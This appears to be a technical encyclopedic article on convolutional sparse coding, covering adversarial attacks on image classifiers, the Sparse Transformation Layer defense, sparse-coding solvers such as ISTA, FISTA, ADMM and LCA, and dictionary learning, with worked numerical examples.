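# Convolutional sparse coding of natural images and its use against adversarial perturbations

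## Adversarial perturbations and sparse models of images

Convolutional sparse coding (CSC) describes a whole image as a sum of small learned patterns, each placed at a few positions in the picture. It is used in computational imaging for tasks such as super-resolution and fusing several photographs into one. *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Sun, Tsai and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019, proposed using CSC for security. The method rebuilds every picture from its sparse description before a neural network classifies it, to remove small changes made by an attacker. It combines research on image classifiers' vulnerability to such changes, which dates from 2013, with older research on the statistics of natural scenes.

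### Classifiers and their fragility

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "bird" or "truck". The classifiers here are neural networks, whose many internal weights a training procedure adjusts until the labels come out right on a large collection of examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\eta$ to an input, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The altered input $x+\eta$ is an adversarial example. In symbols, the attacker wants

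$$d(x+\eta,\,x) < \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f(x+\eta) \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures distance between images and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration: a network labels a photograph "Panda" and then mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first.

The term goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They found such a change for every image they tried. On one small network for handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values between 0 and 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused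 errors on only 5% of the digits. The perturbations also transferred between models, with images computed against one model causing errors in another in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation of adversarial perturbations that needs only a linear score $w^\top x$. Suppose the image has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. With $n = 3072$, $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, the change is about 0.95. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical change is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, about 0.017, or 55 times less. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that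 they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. Their main evidence is the success of an attack that they derived from this assumption and that takes little compute. On this account, a perturbation is effective because it aligns with the weights, so a defense might work by disrupting that alignment even if it cannot shrink the perturbation much.

### Measuring a perturbation

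Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual measures on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Two of them matter here. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \eta_i^2}, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|.$$

Neither L2 nor L-infinity size perfectly measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and papers on attacks and defenses differ in which one they report. Sun and colleagues mostly use relative L2 size, the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, with limits of 0.04 and 0.08. For one test they use an L-infinity limit of 0.031, roughly 8 steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

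The two can be compared using an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, a round figure chosen for illustration, has length $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 27.7$. A relative size of 0.04 then allows a perturbation of length 1.1. Changing every value by 0.031 gives a perturbation of length $0.031 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.7$, a relative size of 0.062.

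| Perturbation of this image | L2 length | Relative L2 size | Root-mean-square change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Every value changed by 0.031 | 1.7 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Relative size 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The L-infinity budget thus falls between the two relative ones, but only for this image and only if the attacker uses all of it on every value. An image half as bright has half the length, so a relative size of 0.04 permits half as much change. Neither kind of budget contains the other. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1.1 can switch one value from fully off to fully on, which an L-infinity limit of 0.031 does not allow.

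A perturbation of relative size 0.04 looks fairly small to the eye, but it is generous for an attacker. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used the same relative size on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their perturbations had length 2,000 against an average image length of about 50,000, both on the 0–255 scale, and they describe the result as quasi-imperceptible. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) estimated the shortest perturbation that changes a label. Its average relative size was 0.023 for one CIFAR-10 network and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a well-known ImageNet network, so 0.04 is about 20 times the GoogLeNet figure.

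### Attacks, and what the attacker uses

Most attacks rely on the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label, and its gradient gives, for each input value, the direction of change that raises it fastest. Six attacks recur in the tests of CSC and its rivals:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image.
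- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats small FGSM steps and clips the image after each one so that no value strays more than $\epsilon$ from the original.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, likewise repeats gradient steps and returns to the permitted set after each, usually from a random starting point within that set.
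- DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest successful perturbation by minimizing its size plus a weighted penalty for failing to change the label.
- A universal perturbation is a single fixed $\eta$, computed from many images, that changes the label of most images to which anyone adds it. Those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at relative size 0.04 worked on 82% to 90% of unseen images, depending on the network.

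The same attack algorithm can test a defense weakly or severely, depending on whether the attacker accounts for the defense. In an uninformed attack, the attacker computes the perturbation without using the defense, usually on the undefended classifier, and submits the result to the defended system, hoping it still works. In an informed attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of the defense to design the perturbation. Much of the literature uses the terms "white-box" and "adaptive" instead. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use "white-box" for knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and anything else the attacker needs, and "adaptive" for an attack built to target a particular defense. The term "white-box" alone can mislead, because an attacker who has all the classifier's weights may still compute the perturbation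 without using the defense, which makes the attack uninformed in the sense used here.

Defenses that seemed strong have often failed against stronger attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on 100% of images. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined, although nearly all of these had been tested with adaptive attacks. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on robustness, and a loose one if the attack was not designed for the defense.

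### Changing the classifier or changing the input

One answer to all this is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on perturbed inputs generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with FGSM on handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in general form:

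$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\eta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $S$ for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximization is the attack, which they carry out with PGD, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against attacks computed on it and 64% against attacks carried over from other models.

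Sun and colleagues object that adversarial training generalizes poorly to attacks not used in training. Mądry and colleagues, however, found that a network trained against PGD also withstood a wide range of other attacks. Their guarantee covers only perturbations inside the chosen set $S$, so the objection still applies to attacks outside it.

The alternative to training a classifier on attacks is to clean its input. Such a defense applies a transformation $T$ to every image $x$ and classifies $T(x)$. Before 2018, researchers had tried JPEG compression, median filters, smoothing by total variation (which penalizes differences between neighboring pixels), rebuilding images from pieces of clean ones, and neural networks trained to produce natural-looking pictures. This approach is attractive because one transformation can serve many classifiers and doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's method.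 Sun and colleagues argue that the simpler filters remove only small perturbations and also remove image detail, and that the generative networks do not scale well to large images.

Altering an adversarial image does not necessarily make the classifier label it correctly. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier, which still mislabeled a large fraction of them. A useful transformation has to keep what belongs to the scene and remove the rest, which requires some model of what natural images are like.

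### Sparse codes for natural images

An image made of random pixel values almost always looks like television static. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) describe natural scenes as "a minuscule fraction" of all possible images. They conjectured that these scenes have sparse structure, meaning that any one of them can be built from a small number of elements in a much larger set. The set is called a dictionary, and its elements are called atoms. A code lists how much of each atom to use, and it is sparse if most of its entries are zero.

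For example, suppose a patch has two pixels and the dictionary has three atoms, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,\,0.71)$, each of length about 1. The patch $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two atoms, and it is also about 1.41 times the third. A method that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes will choose the second description, which uses one atom with a coefficient of 1.41, over the first, which uses two atoms with coefficients that sum to 2. The patch has more than one description because the dictionary has more atoms than the patch has pixels. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the effective dimension of its input.

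In *Nature* in June 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had a computer learn the atoms from photographs. For a patch $p$, with atoms $d_i$ and coefficients $a_i$, they minimized

$$\Big\|p - \sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma),$$

where $S$ is a cost that favors a few large coefficients over many middling ones, $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity against accuracy. The procedure alternates. It finds the coefficients for each patch with the atoms fixed, then nudges the atoms to reduce the error that remains. They trained 192 atoms, random at the start, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, and the atoms settled after about 400,000 presentations.

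Nearly all of the learned atoms look like short pieces of edge. Each occupies a small part of the patch, has an orientation, and is either coarse or fine. The edges emerged from requiring both accuracy and sparsity, without being built into the procedure. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain the visual cortex, where cells at the first stage of processing respond to similar patterns, but the result is also relevant to filtering images. They compared their method with principal components analysis, which looks for mutually orthogonal patterns that capture the most variance. Those patterns spread over the whole patch, and they are practically the same when learned from noise with the same mix of coarse and fine variation as a natural image. They therefore cannot be used to distinguish a natural image from such noise, whereas the sparse dictionary responds to edges, which the noise lacks. The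 sparse descriptions are still approximate, with a mean squared error in the experiment equal to 10% of the variance of the images.

Coding an image patch by patch has drawbacks when the goal is to reconstruct the whole image. If the image is cut into separate tiles, an edge that crosses a seam gets two unrelated descriptions, and the same edge moved three pixels to the left needs different atoms. The dictionary therefore has to contain the pattern at every position within the tile, and the atoms of Olshausen and Field do vary in position as well as orientation and scale. Overlapping patches hide the seams but multiply the computation. A single-channel image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 625 patches of 8 by 8, so describing 1,024 pixels means coding 40,000 values. A pixel away from the border belongs to 64 patches, which are coded independently and can give it different values. Averaging those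 values makes the image less sharp. CSC instead fits the whole image at once with a sum of small filters from a single set, each of which can be placed anywhere in the image.

Sun and colleagues used convolutional sparse coding as a defense. Their Sparse Transformation Layer (STL) finds a sparse code for each input, attacked or not, using filters (typically 64) learned from clean photographs, and rebuilds the picture from that code alone. The classifier receives only the rebuilt picture $T(x)$. They want a clean image and its attacked version to be much closer together after rebuilding than before, and the classifier to label both correctly. They hope that a few filters are enough to represent the edges and surfaces of a real scene, whereas a perturbation computed from a network's gradients would need many small coefficients, which the penalty on the code sets to zero. Because the rebuilt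 pictures look slightly different from ordinary photographs, Sun and colleagues also train a new classifier on rebuilt versions of the clean training images.

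## Computing the sparse convolutional code of an image

A convolutional code is single-valued and jointly optimized over the whole image, unlike the separate codes of overlapping patches, as Wohlberg notes in *Efficient Algorithms for Convolutional Sparse Representations* (2015). Computing the code means holding the filters fixed and finding the feature maps, the arrays that record where and how strongly each filter occurs. The STL does this for every input image, so the solver's speed and accuracy both matter.

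### The objective

Let $x$ be a grayscale image with $N$ pixels, $d_1,\dots,d_K$ the filters and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ their feature maps. The convolution $d_k * z_k$ puts a copy of the filter $d_k$ at every nonzero position of $z_k$, multiplies it by the value there, and adds the copies up where they overlap. The sparse code is the set of maps that minimizes

$$\frac12\Big\|x-\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k * z_k\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|z_k\|_1 .$$

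The first term is half the squared reconstruction error, and the ½ only cancels the 2 that appears in the derivative. In the second term, $\|z_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a map, and the sparsity weight $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum relative to the error. The absolute value pulls an entry toward zero with the same strength $\lambda$ however small the entry is, so an entry that improves the fit too little ends at exactly zero. A squared penalty pulls less as an entry shrinks, so it leaves many tiny entries. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but it would make the problem much harder to solve.

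The filters need a fixed scale. Otherwise, making every filter ten times larger and every code entry ten times smaller would reduce the penalty without changing the image. *Robust Foreground-Background Separation for Severely-Degraded Videos Using Convolutional Sparse Representation Modeling* (2025) therefore limits each filter to a length of at most 1.

Values of $\lambda$ are directly comparable only between papers that write the objective the same way and use the same pixel scale. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) omits the ½, so a weight of 0.2 in the formula above corresponds to 0.4 in theirs. A weight of 0.2 for pixels between 0 and 1 corresponds to 51 for pixels between 0 and 255.

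Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding*, also describe a statistical interpretation of the objective. The minimizer is the most probable code if the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise and the code entries follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. An adversarial perturbation is not Gaussian noise, so this interpretation gives no guarantee against an attacker.

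For color images, Sun and colleagues use a separate pattern in each filter for red, green and blue, with one feature map for all three:

$$x_c \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_{k,c} * z_k ,\qquad c\in\{\text{red, green, blue}\}.$$

Each code entry thus places all three patterns together, in fixed proportion. With 64 filters and a 32 by 32 pixel image, the code has $64\times 1{,}024 = 65{,}536$ entries, a third as many as with separate maps for each channel.

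### The same problem with one large dictionary

Convolution is linear, so a matrix can do the same work. Give the matrix $D$ one column for every filter at every position, and stack all the feature maps into one long vector $z$. The objective becomes

$$\min_z\;\frac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

which is the ordinary sparse coding problem, known in statistics as the lasso and in signal processing as basis pursuit denoising. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2016), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, describe $D$ for a single-channel signal as $K$ banded circulant matrices side by side. Each column of such a matrix is the previous column moved along by one sample, and nearly all of its entries are zero.

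For the color image above, $D$ has 3,072 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 200 million entries. The filters, each 8 by 8 pixels in three colors, contain only 12,288 numbers in total, so programs never store $D$. They compute $Dz$ by convolving the maps with the filters, and $D^\top r$, the inner products of an image $r$ with every shifted filter, by sliding each filter across $r$.

With the filters fixed, the problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. More than one code may reach the minimum, but all such codes give the same reconstruction $Dz$. The rebuilt image $T(x)=Dz$ therefore depends on the filters and $\lambda$ but not on the solver, provided the solver converges.

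### A case solved by hand

Take a signal of six samples, $x=(0,3,3,0,0,0)$, a single filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which has length 1, and $\lambda=0.2$. The filter fits at five positions, so the code has five entries. At position 2 the filter covers the two samples of value 3, and its inner product with the signal is $6/\sqrt2=4.243$. If only that entry is nonzero, with value $a$, the objective is

$$\tfrac12\,(18-2\cdot 4.243\,a+a^2)+0.2\,a ,$$

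and setting its derivative to zero gives $a=4.243-0.2=4.043$. The reconstruction is $4.043/\sqrt2=2.859$ at the second and third samples and zero elsewhere:

$$T(x)=(0,\;2.859,\;2.859,\;0,\;0,\;0).$$

A test that works for any CSC problem can confirm that no other code does better. Let $r=x-Dz$ be the part of the signal that the code leaves out. At the minimum, the inner product of $r$ with a shifted filter equals $\lambda$ times the sign of the code entry wherever that entry is nonzero, and is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value wherever the entry is zero. Here $r=(0,0.141,0.141,0,0,0)$, and the five inner products are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The solution is correct because the inner product at the active position is 0.2, which equals $\lambda$, and the others are smaller.

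Setting $a=4.243$ would reproduce the signal exactly, but the objective would be $0.2\times4.243=0.849$. The chosen code has a lower objective of 0.829, of which 0.020 is error. An empty code would have an objective of 9.

### ISTA: a gradient step and a soft threshold

Real images have thousands of overlapping candidates, and solving by hand gives way to iteration. The simplest method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts from a code of zeros and repeats three operations:

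1. Compute the residual $r=x-Dz$.
2. Move the code in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, $v=z+t\,D^\top r$, where $t$ is the step size.
3. Replace $z$ by $S_{t\lambda}(v)$, where $S_\gamma(v)=\mathrm{sign}(v)\max(|v|-\gamma,\,0)$.

The soft threshold $S_\gamma$ sets every entry with absolute value below $\gamma$ to zero and moves every other entry toward zero by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.2$, for example, 0.15 becomes 0 and $-1$ becomes $-0.8$.

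The step size must not be too large; $1/L$ is safe, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. Beck and Teboulle note that $L$ can be hard to compute in large problems, and they give a rule that finds a workable step by trial. For single-channel convolutional dictionaries, $L$ is easy to compute. It is the largest value, over all frequencies, of the sum of the squared magnitudes of the filters' Fourier transforms. For the filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ that value is 2, so $t=\tfrac12$ is safe. The following run uses this step size on the six-sample signal.

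| ISTA step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 2.021 | 0.961 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 2.552 | 0.936 | −0.140 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.527 | 3.196 | 0.613 | −0.183 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 3.732 | 0.177 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 3.971 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.042 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 0 | 4.043 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighboring copies of the filter share a sample, so each of them matches part of the signal, and the early codes use three or four copies where one is enough. After five steps, the reconstruction is $(0.37,\,2.63,\,2.69,\,0.30,\,-0.13,\,0)$, which is too small in the middle and nonzero in samples that should be zero. The code also fails the inner-product test, because the inner product with the residual is 0.477 instead of 0.2 at position 2 and about zero at position 1, where the code is still nonzero.

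### FISTA: the same step with momentum

FISTA, the fast version that Beck and Teboulle introduced, performs the same gradient step and threshold but starts them from a point slightly ahead of the current code, in the direction of its latest movement. After step $n$ that point is

$$y^{(n+1)}=z^{(n)}+\frac{q_n-1}{q_{n+1}}\big(z^{(n)}-z^{(n-1)}\big),\qquad q_{n+1}=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4q_n^2}}{2},\quad q_1=1 .$$

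The weight on the latest movement starts at zero and increases toward 1. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University use the simpler weight $(n-2)/(n+1)$ when computing step $n$. The extra arithmetic is negligible compared with the convolutions.

Beck and Teboulle proved that after $n$ steps the objective exceeds its minimum by at most $LR^2/(2n)$ for ISTA and $2LR^2/(n+1)^2$ for FISTA, where $R$ is the distance from the starting code to a solution. After 100 steps, FISTA's bound is about 25 times smaller than ISTA's. Their experiments, which sharpened blurred photographs using wavelets rather than learned filters, showed a similar advantage. On one standard test photograph, FISTA reduced the objective to 0.240 in 100 steps, while ISTA reached only 0.245 in 1,000. On a problem with a known solution, FISTA needed 275 steps to get as close as ISTA did in 10,000.

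### ADMM in the Fourier domain

Sun and colleagues compute their codes with ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps two copies of the code: $z$, which handles the reconstruction error, and $y$, which handles the penalty. A third array $u$ accumulates the disagreement between them and pushes them together. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg (2017), in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, write one iteration as

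$$\begin{aligned}
z &\leftarrow \text{the solution of } (D^\top D+\rho I)\,z = D^\top x+\rho\,(y-u),\\
y &\leftarrow S_{\lambda/\rho}(z+u),\\
u &\leftarrow u+z-y .
\end{aligned}$$

The number $\rho$ sets how strongly the method ties the copies together. It strongly affects the speed, but it doesn't change the solution.

The updates of $y$ and $u$ are cheap, but the update of $z$ looks hopeless, since for the small color image it means solving 65,536 equations in as many unknowns. The Fourier transform makes it manageable because it turns convolution into multiplication. Each frequency of the image then depends only on the same frequency of the feature maps, and the big system splits into 1,024 separate systems with 64 unknowns each. For a grayscale image, collect the complex conjugates of the filters' 64 values at one frequency in a vector $a$, and write $b$ for the right-hand side there.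 The system is $(aa^{H}+\rho I)\hat z=b$, where $a^H$ is the conjugate transpose, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its exact solution:

$$\hat z=\frac1\rho\left(b-\frac{a^{H}b}{\rho+a^{H}a}\,a\right).$$

This takes one inner product and one subtraction per frequency, with no inner loop. When three color channels share the maps, each system contains three $aa^H$ terms instead of one, and applying the formula three times solves it.

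Fourier transforms treat the image as if its left edge joined its right and its top joined its bottom, which affects the result at the borders. Bristow and Lucey also point out that $y$, which comes out of the threshold, contains exact zeros, while $z$ is only close to sparse. A program that needs a truly sparse code should therefore keep $y$ when it stops.

### The locally competitive algorithm

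Christopher Rozell and colleagues introduced the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) in 2008 as a model of how nerve cells could compute a sparse code. Every code entry has a unit with an internal state $u$ and an output $a=S_\lambda(u)$, which is zero until the state exceeds $\lambda$ in size. The states change according to

$$u\leftarrow u+\delta\,\big[D^\top x-u-(D^\top D-I)\,a\big],$$

where $\delta$ is a small step. The term $D^\top x$ drives each unit by how well its shifted filter matches the image, and $-u$ makes the state decay. The last term is the competition. Each active unit suppresses the others in proportion to the inner product between their shifted filters, so it strongly inhibits units that stand for nearly the same pattern and has no effect on those whose filters do not overlap its own.

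In the six-sample example, neighboring copies of the filter have an inner product of 0.5. The signal drives unit 1 with a strength of 2.121, more than ten times the threshold. Once unit 2 reaches its final output of 4.043, it inhibits unit 1 by half that amount, so the state of unit 1 settles at $2.121-2.021=0.1$. This is below the threshold, so unit 1 outputs zero.

LCA closely resembles ISTA. With $\delta=1$, the update reduces to $u=a+D^\top(x-Da)$ followed by a threshold, which is ISTA with a step size of 1. *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the discrete form with the absolute-value penalty matches ISTA mathematically. Many users of LCA replace the soft threshold with a hard one, which leaves the surviving entries at full size. This makes the problem nonconvex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

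### Choosing a solver and recognizing an unfinished run

ADMM is the usual choice on ordinary computers. Farshad G. (2021), in *Efficient ADMM-based Algorithms for Convolutional Sparse Coding*, writes that the most efficient methods are based on ADMM combined with the Fourier transform, and *Efficient Chambolle-Pock based algorithms for Convoltional sparse representation* (2025) repeats that assessment while proposing an alternative. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg report that FISTA, with its gradient computed by Fourier transform, is generally slower than ADMM but comes fairly close at the larger values of $\lambda$ that are typical when learning filters. FISTA is also easier to program, and it works with any treatment of the borders because it needs only convolutions and correlations. Plain ISTA is mainly useful as a baseline and as a template for neural networks whose layers imitate its steps.

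LCA suits chips made of simple neuron-like units that communicate only when active, because it works the same way. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) compares 1,000 iterations of LCA on one such chip, Intel's Loihi 2, with 1,000 on a workstation graphics processor. With 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels at every position of a 100 by 100 image and $\lambda=0.15$, the chip took 5.5 seconds and the graphics processor 0.10 seconds, but the chip used 3.5 joules and the graphics processor 15.1. With 3 by 3 filters at every second pixel of a full-size image and $\lambda=1.5$, the chip took 0.19 seconds and the graphics processor 0.10 seconds, but the chip used about 89 times less energy. Larger filters did not run reliably on the chip, which for now rules out the 8 by 8 filters of the STL.

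With any solver, the result depends on the step size, the starting point and the stopping rule. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting* (2014), a review of the family of methods that includes ISTA and FISTA, calls their performance highly sensitive to such details. Stopping early on a photograph causes the same problems as those in the early rows of the table. In the *WARP-LCA* experiments on CIFAR-10 images, LCA with a hard threshold averaged 1,559 nonzero entries after 100 iterations and 1,275 after 1,000. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how close the reconstruction is to the original, rose from 27.6 to 31.0 decibels. On a larger photograph of a pet, Kasenbacher and colleagues still saw faded colors in the lightest and darkest areas after 300 iterations. A defense that stops early therefore applies a different $T$ from the one its $\lambda$ implies, and a classifier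 trained on the output of 1,000 iterations may not work well on the output of 100.

Kasenbacher and colleagues reduce the number of iterations by using a neural network to predict the solver's starting state. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their method matched the PSNR of 1,000 ordinary iterations in fewer than 100. When the method is used as a defense, however, an attacker may also be able to corrupt the network's prediction. With the soft threshold, a bad prediction only makes the solver take longer, provided it runs to convergence, but with a hard threshold it can change the final code.

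Even after the solver has finished, the code can depend on where the image was cropped. In *Variations on the CSC model*, Rey-Otero, Sulam and Elad (2018) coded two crops of the same photograph, one shifted by four pixels relative to the other. The codes differed even after realignment, most visibly in smooth regions, because the position of the border influenced how the filters fitted together far away from it. More iterations do not remove this effect, since it comes from the objective.

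### Why T is not a true projection

Sun and colleagues call $T(x)$ the projection of $x$ onto their quasi-natural image space. A mathematical projection satisfies $T(T(x))=T(x)$, but $T$ does not in the six-sample example. Applying $T$ to $(0,\,2.859,\,2.859,\,0,\,0,\,0)$ gives an inner product of 4.043 at position 2, which the threshold reduces to 3.843. The new reconstruction has height 2.717. Each further pass subtracts another 0.2 from the code, until the 22nd application of $T$ returns a blank signal.

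This happens because the penalty shrinks the entries it keeps as well as removing the weak ones. An isolated entry that is kept shrinks by $\lambda$, whatever its size. In the example, that is 5% of the original 4.243, but it would be 40% of an entry of 0.5, so faint detail loses proportionally more, even in a clean image. For the same reason, a user of the defense should pass images through $T$ the same number of times in training and in use.

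The discarded part, $x-T(x)$, however, is a projection in the strict sense. With the filters fixed, it is the signal closest to $x$ among all signals whose inner product with every shifted filter is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. In the example it is $(0,\,0.141,\,0.141,\,0,\,0,\,0)$, and applying $T$ to it gives zero.

### What "low-dimensional" means

Sun and colleagues also call their space low-dimensional, and describe it as made up of several low-dimensional linear subspaces, one for each cluster of similar training images. The code is not low-dimensional in the everyday sense, since it has 65,536 entries for an image with 3,072 pixel values. The filters also don't confine the reconstruction to a small linear subspace. At each spatial frequency, a color image has three values to match, and the code has 64 numbers to match them with. Unless the filters are degenerate, some code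 reproduces any image exactly, even pure static or an adversarial example, and $T(x)$ approaches $x$ as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

The restriction comes from how few entries are active. If a code has $s$ nonzero entries, the reconstruction is a combination of $s$ shifted filters and lies in a subspace of at most $s$ dimensions. A different choice of active entries gives a different subspace. In the six-sample example, the signals that need one entry form five lines in a six-dimensional space, and those that need two form ten planes. If, for illustration, 300 of the 65,536 entries are active, there are more than $10^{800}$ possible subspaces. Each has at most 300 dimensions, compared with the image's 3,072, but together they cover a great variety of pictures.

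Rozell, in *Dimensionality reduction and efficient coding*, contrasts sparse coding with principal components analysis, which finds the single best subspace for all the data. Sparse coding learns a collection of subspaces and picks the best one for each input. An attacker's change to the input can therefore alter which filters are active as well as their strengths.

In practice, the size of the subspaces depends on $\lambda$ and on the image. Rey-Otero and colleagues coded a standard grayscale test photograph with 64 fixed wave-like patterns of 8 by 8 pixels, at a quality of 30 decibels. About 70% of the positions had no active filter and most of the others had just one, so the code used at least three nonzero entries for every ten pixels. The 1,275 entries that Kasenbacher and colleagues counted for CIFAR-10 images amount to 42% of the 3,072 pixel values. With a soft threshold and only 100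 iterations, their LCA codes averaged 3,465 nonzero entries. This exceeds the number of pixel values, so a code of that size does not guarantee a reduction in dimension.

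## Learning the filters from clean images

The solvers described so far start from a given set of filters. To obtain the filters, a program searches for a set that gives a whole collection of training images accurate and sparse codes, a task that researchers call convolutional dictionary learning. The objective is the one for a single image, summed over $J$ training images, with the filters now among the unknowns:

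$$\min_{d,\,z}\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac12\Big\|x_j-\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k * z_{j,k}\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|z_{j,k}\|_1\right)\quad\text{with}\quad \|d_k\|_2\le 1 .$$

Here $z_{j,k}$ is the feature map of filter $k$ in image $j$. The formula contains no class labels or attacks, so the procedure needs only clean photographs.

### Alternating between codes and filters

Nearly all methods alternate between two steps, as Olshausen and Field's did:

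1. Fix the filters and compute the sparse code of every training image.
2. Fix the codes and change the filters to reduce the squared error, keeping the length of each filter at most 1.

Suppose the training set contains only the six-sample signal $x=(0,3,3,0,0,0)$ from the previous section, $\lambda=0.2$, and the single filter starts at $(0.8,\,0.6)$. The filter's second entry is too small, so the best code adds a small second copy of the filter one sample to the right. The filter step then makes the two entries more equal, which makes the second copy less useful.

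| Round | Code at positions 2 and 3 | Objective after code step | New filter | Objective after filter step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.825, 0.364 | 0.949 | (0.744, 0.668) | 0.894 |
| 2 | 4.019, 0.036 | 0.853 | (0.710, 0.704) | 0.832 |
| 3 | 4.043, 0 | 0.829 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.829 |

After three rounds, the filter is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the code has a single nonzero entry. The objective never increases, because each step minimizes it over either the filter or the code while holding the other fixed.

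The limit on length stops the program from lowering the penalty by rescaling. Bristow and Lucey point out that "at most 1" is enough, because the penalty pushes the filters up to the limit anyway. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg require a length of exactly 1 and report that the choice makes no significant difference in practice. It does matter for the theory, because the filters of length at most 1 form a solid ball, which is convex, while those of length exactly 1 form only its surface, which is not.

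Writing the limit as an inequality makes the filter step convex, like the code step. The whole problem is still not convex, because it multiplies unknown filters by unknown codes. In the example, reversing the signs of both the filter and the code leaves the objective at 0.829. Halfway between these two solutions, the filter and the code are both zero and the objective is 9, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

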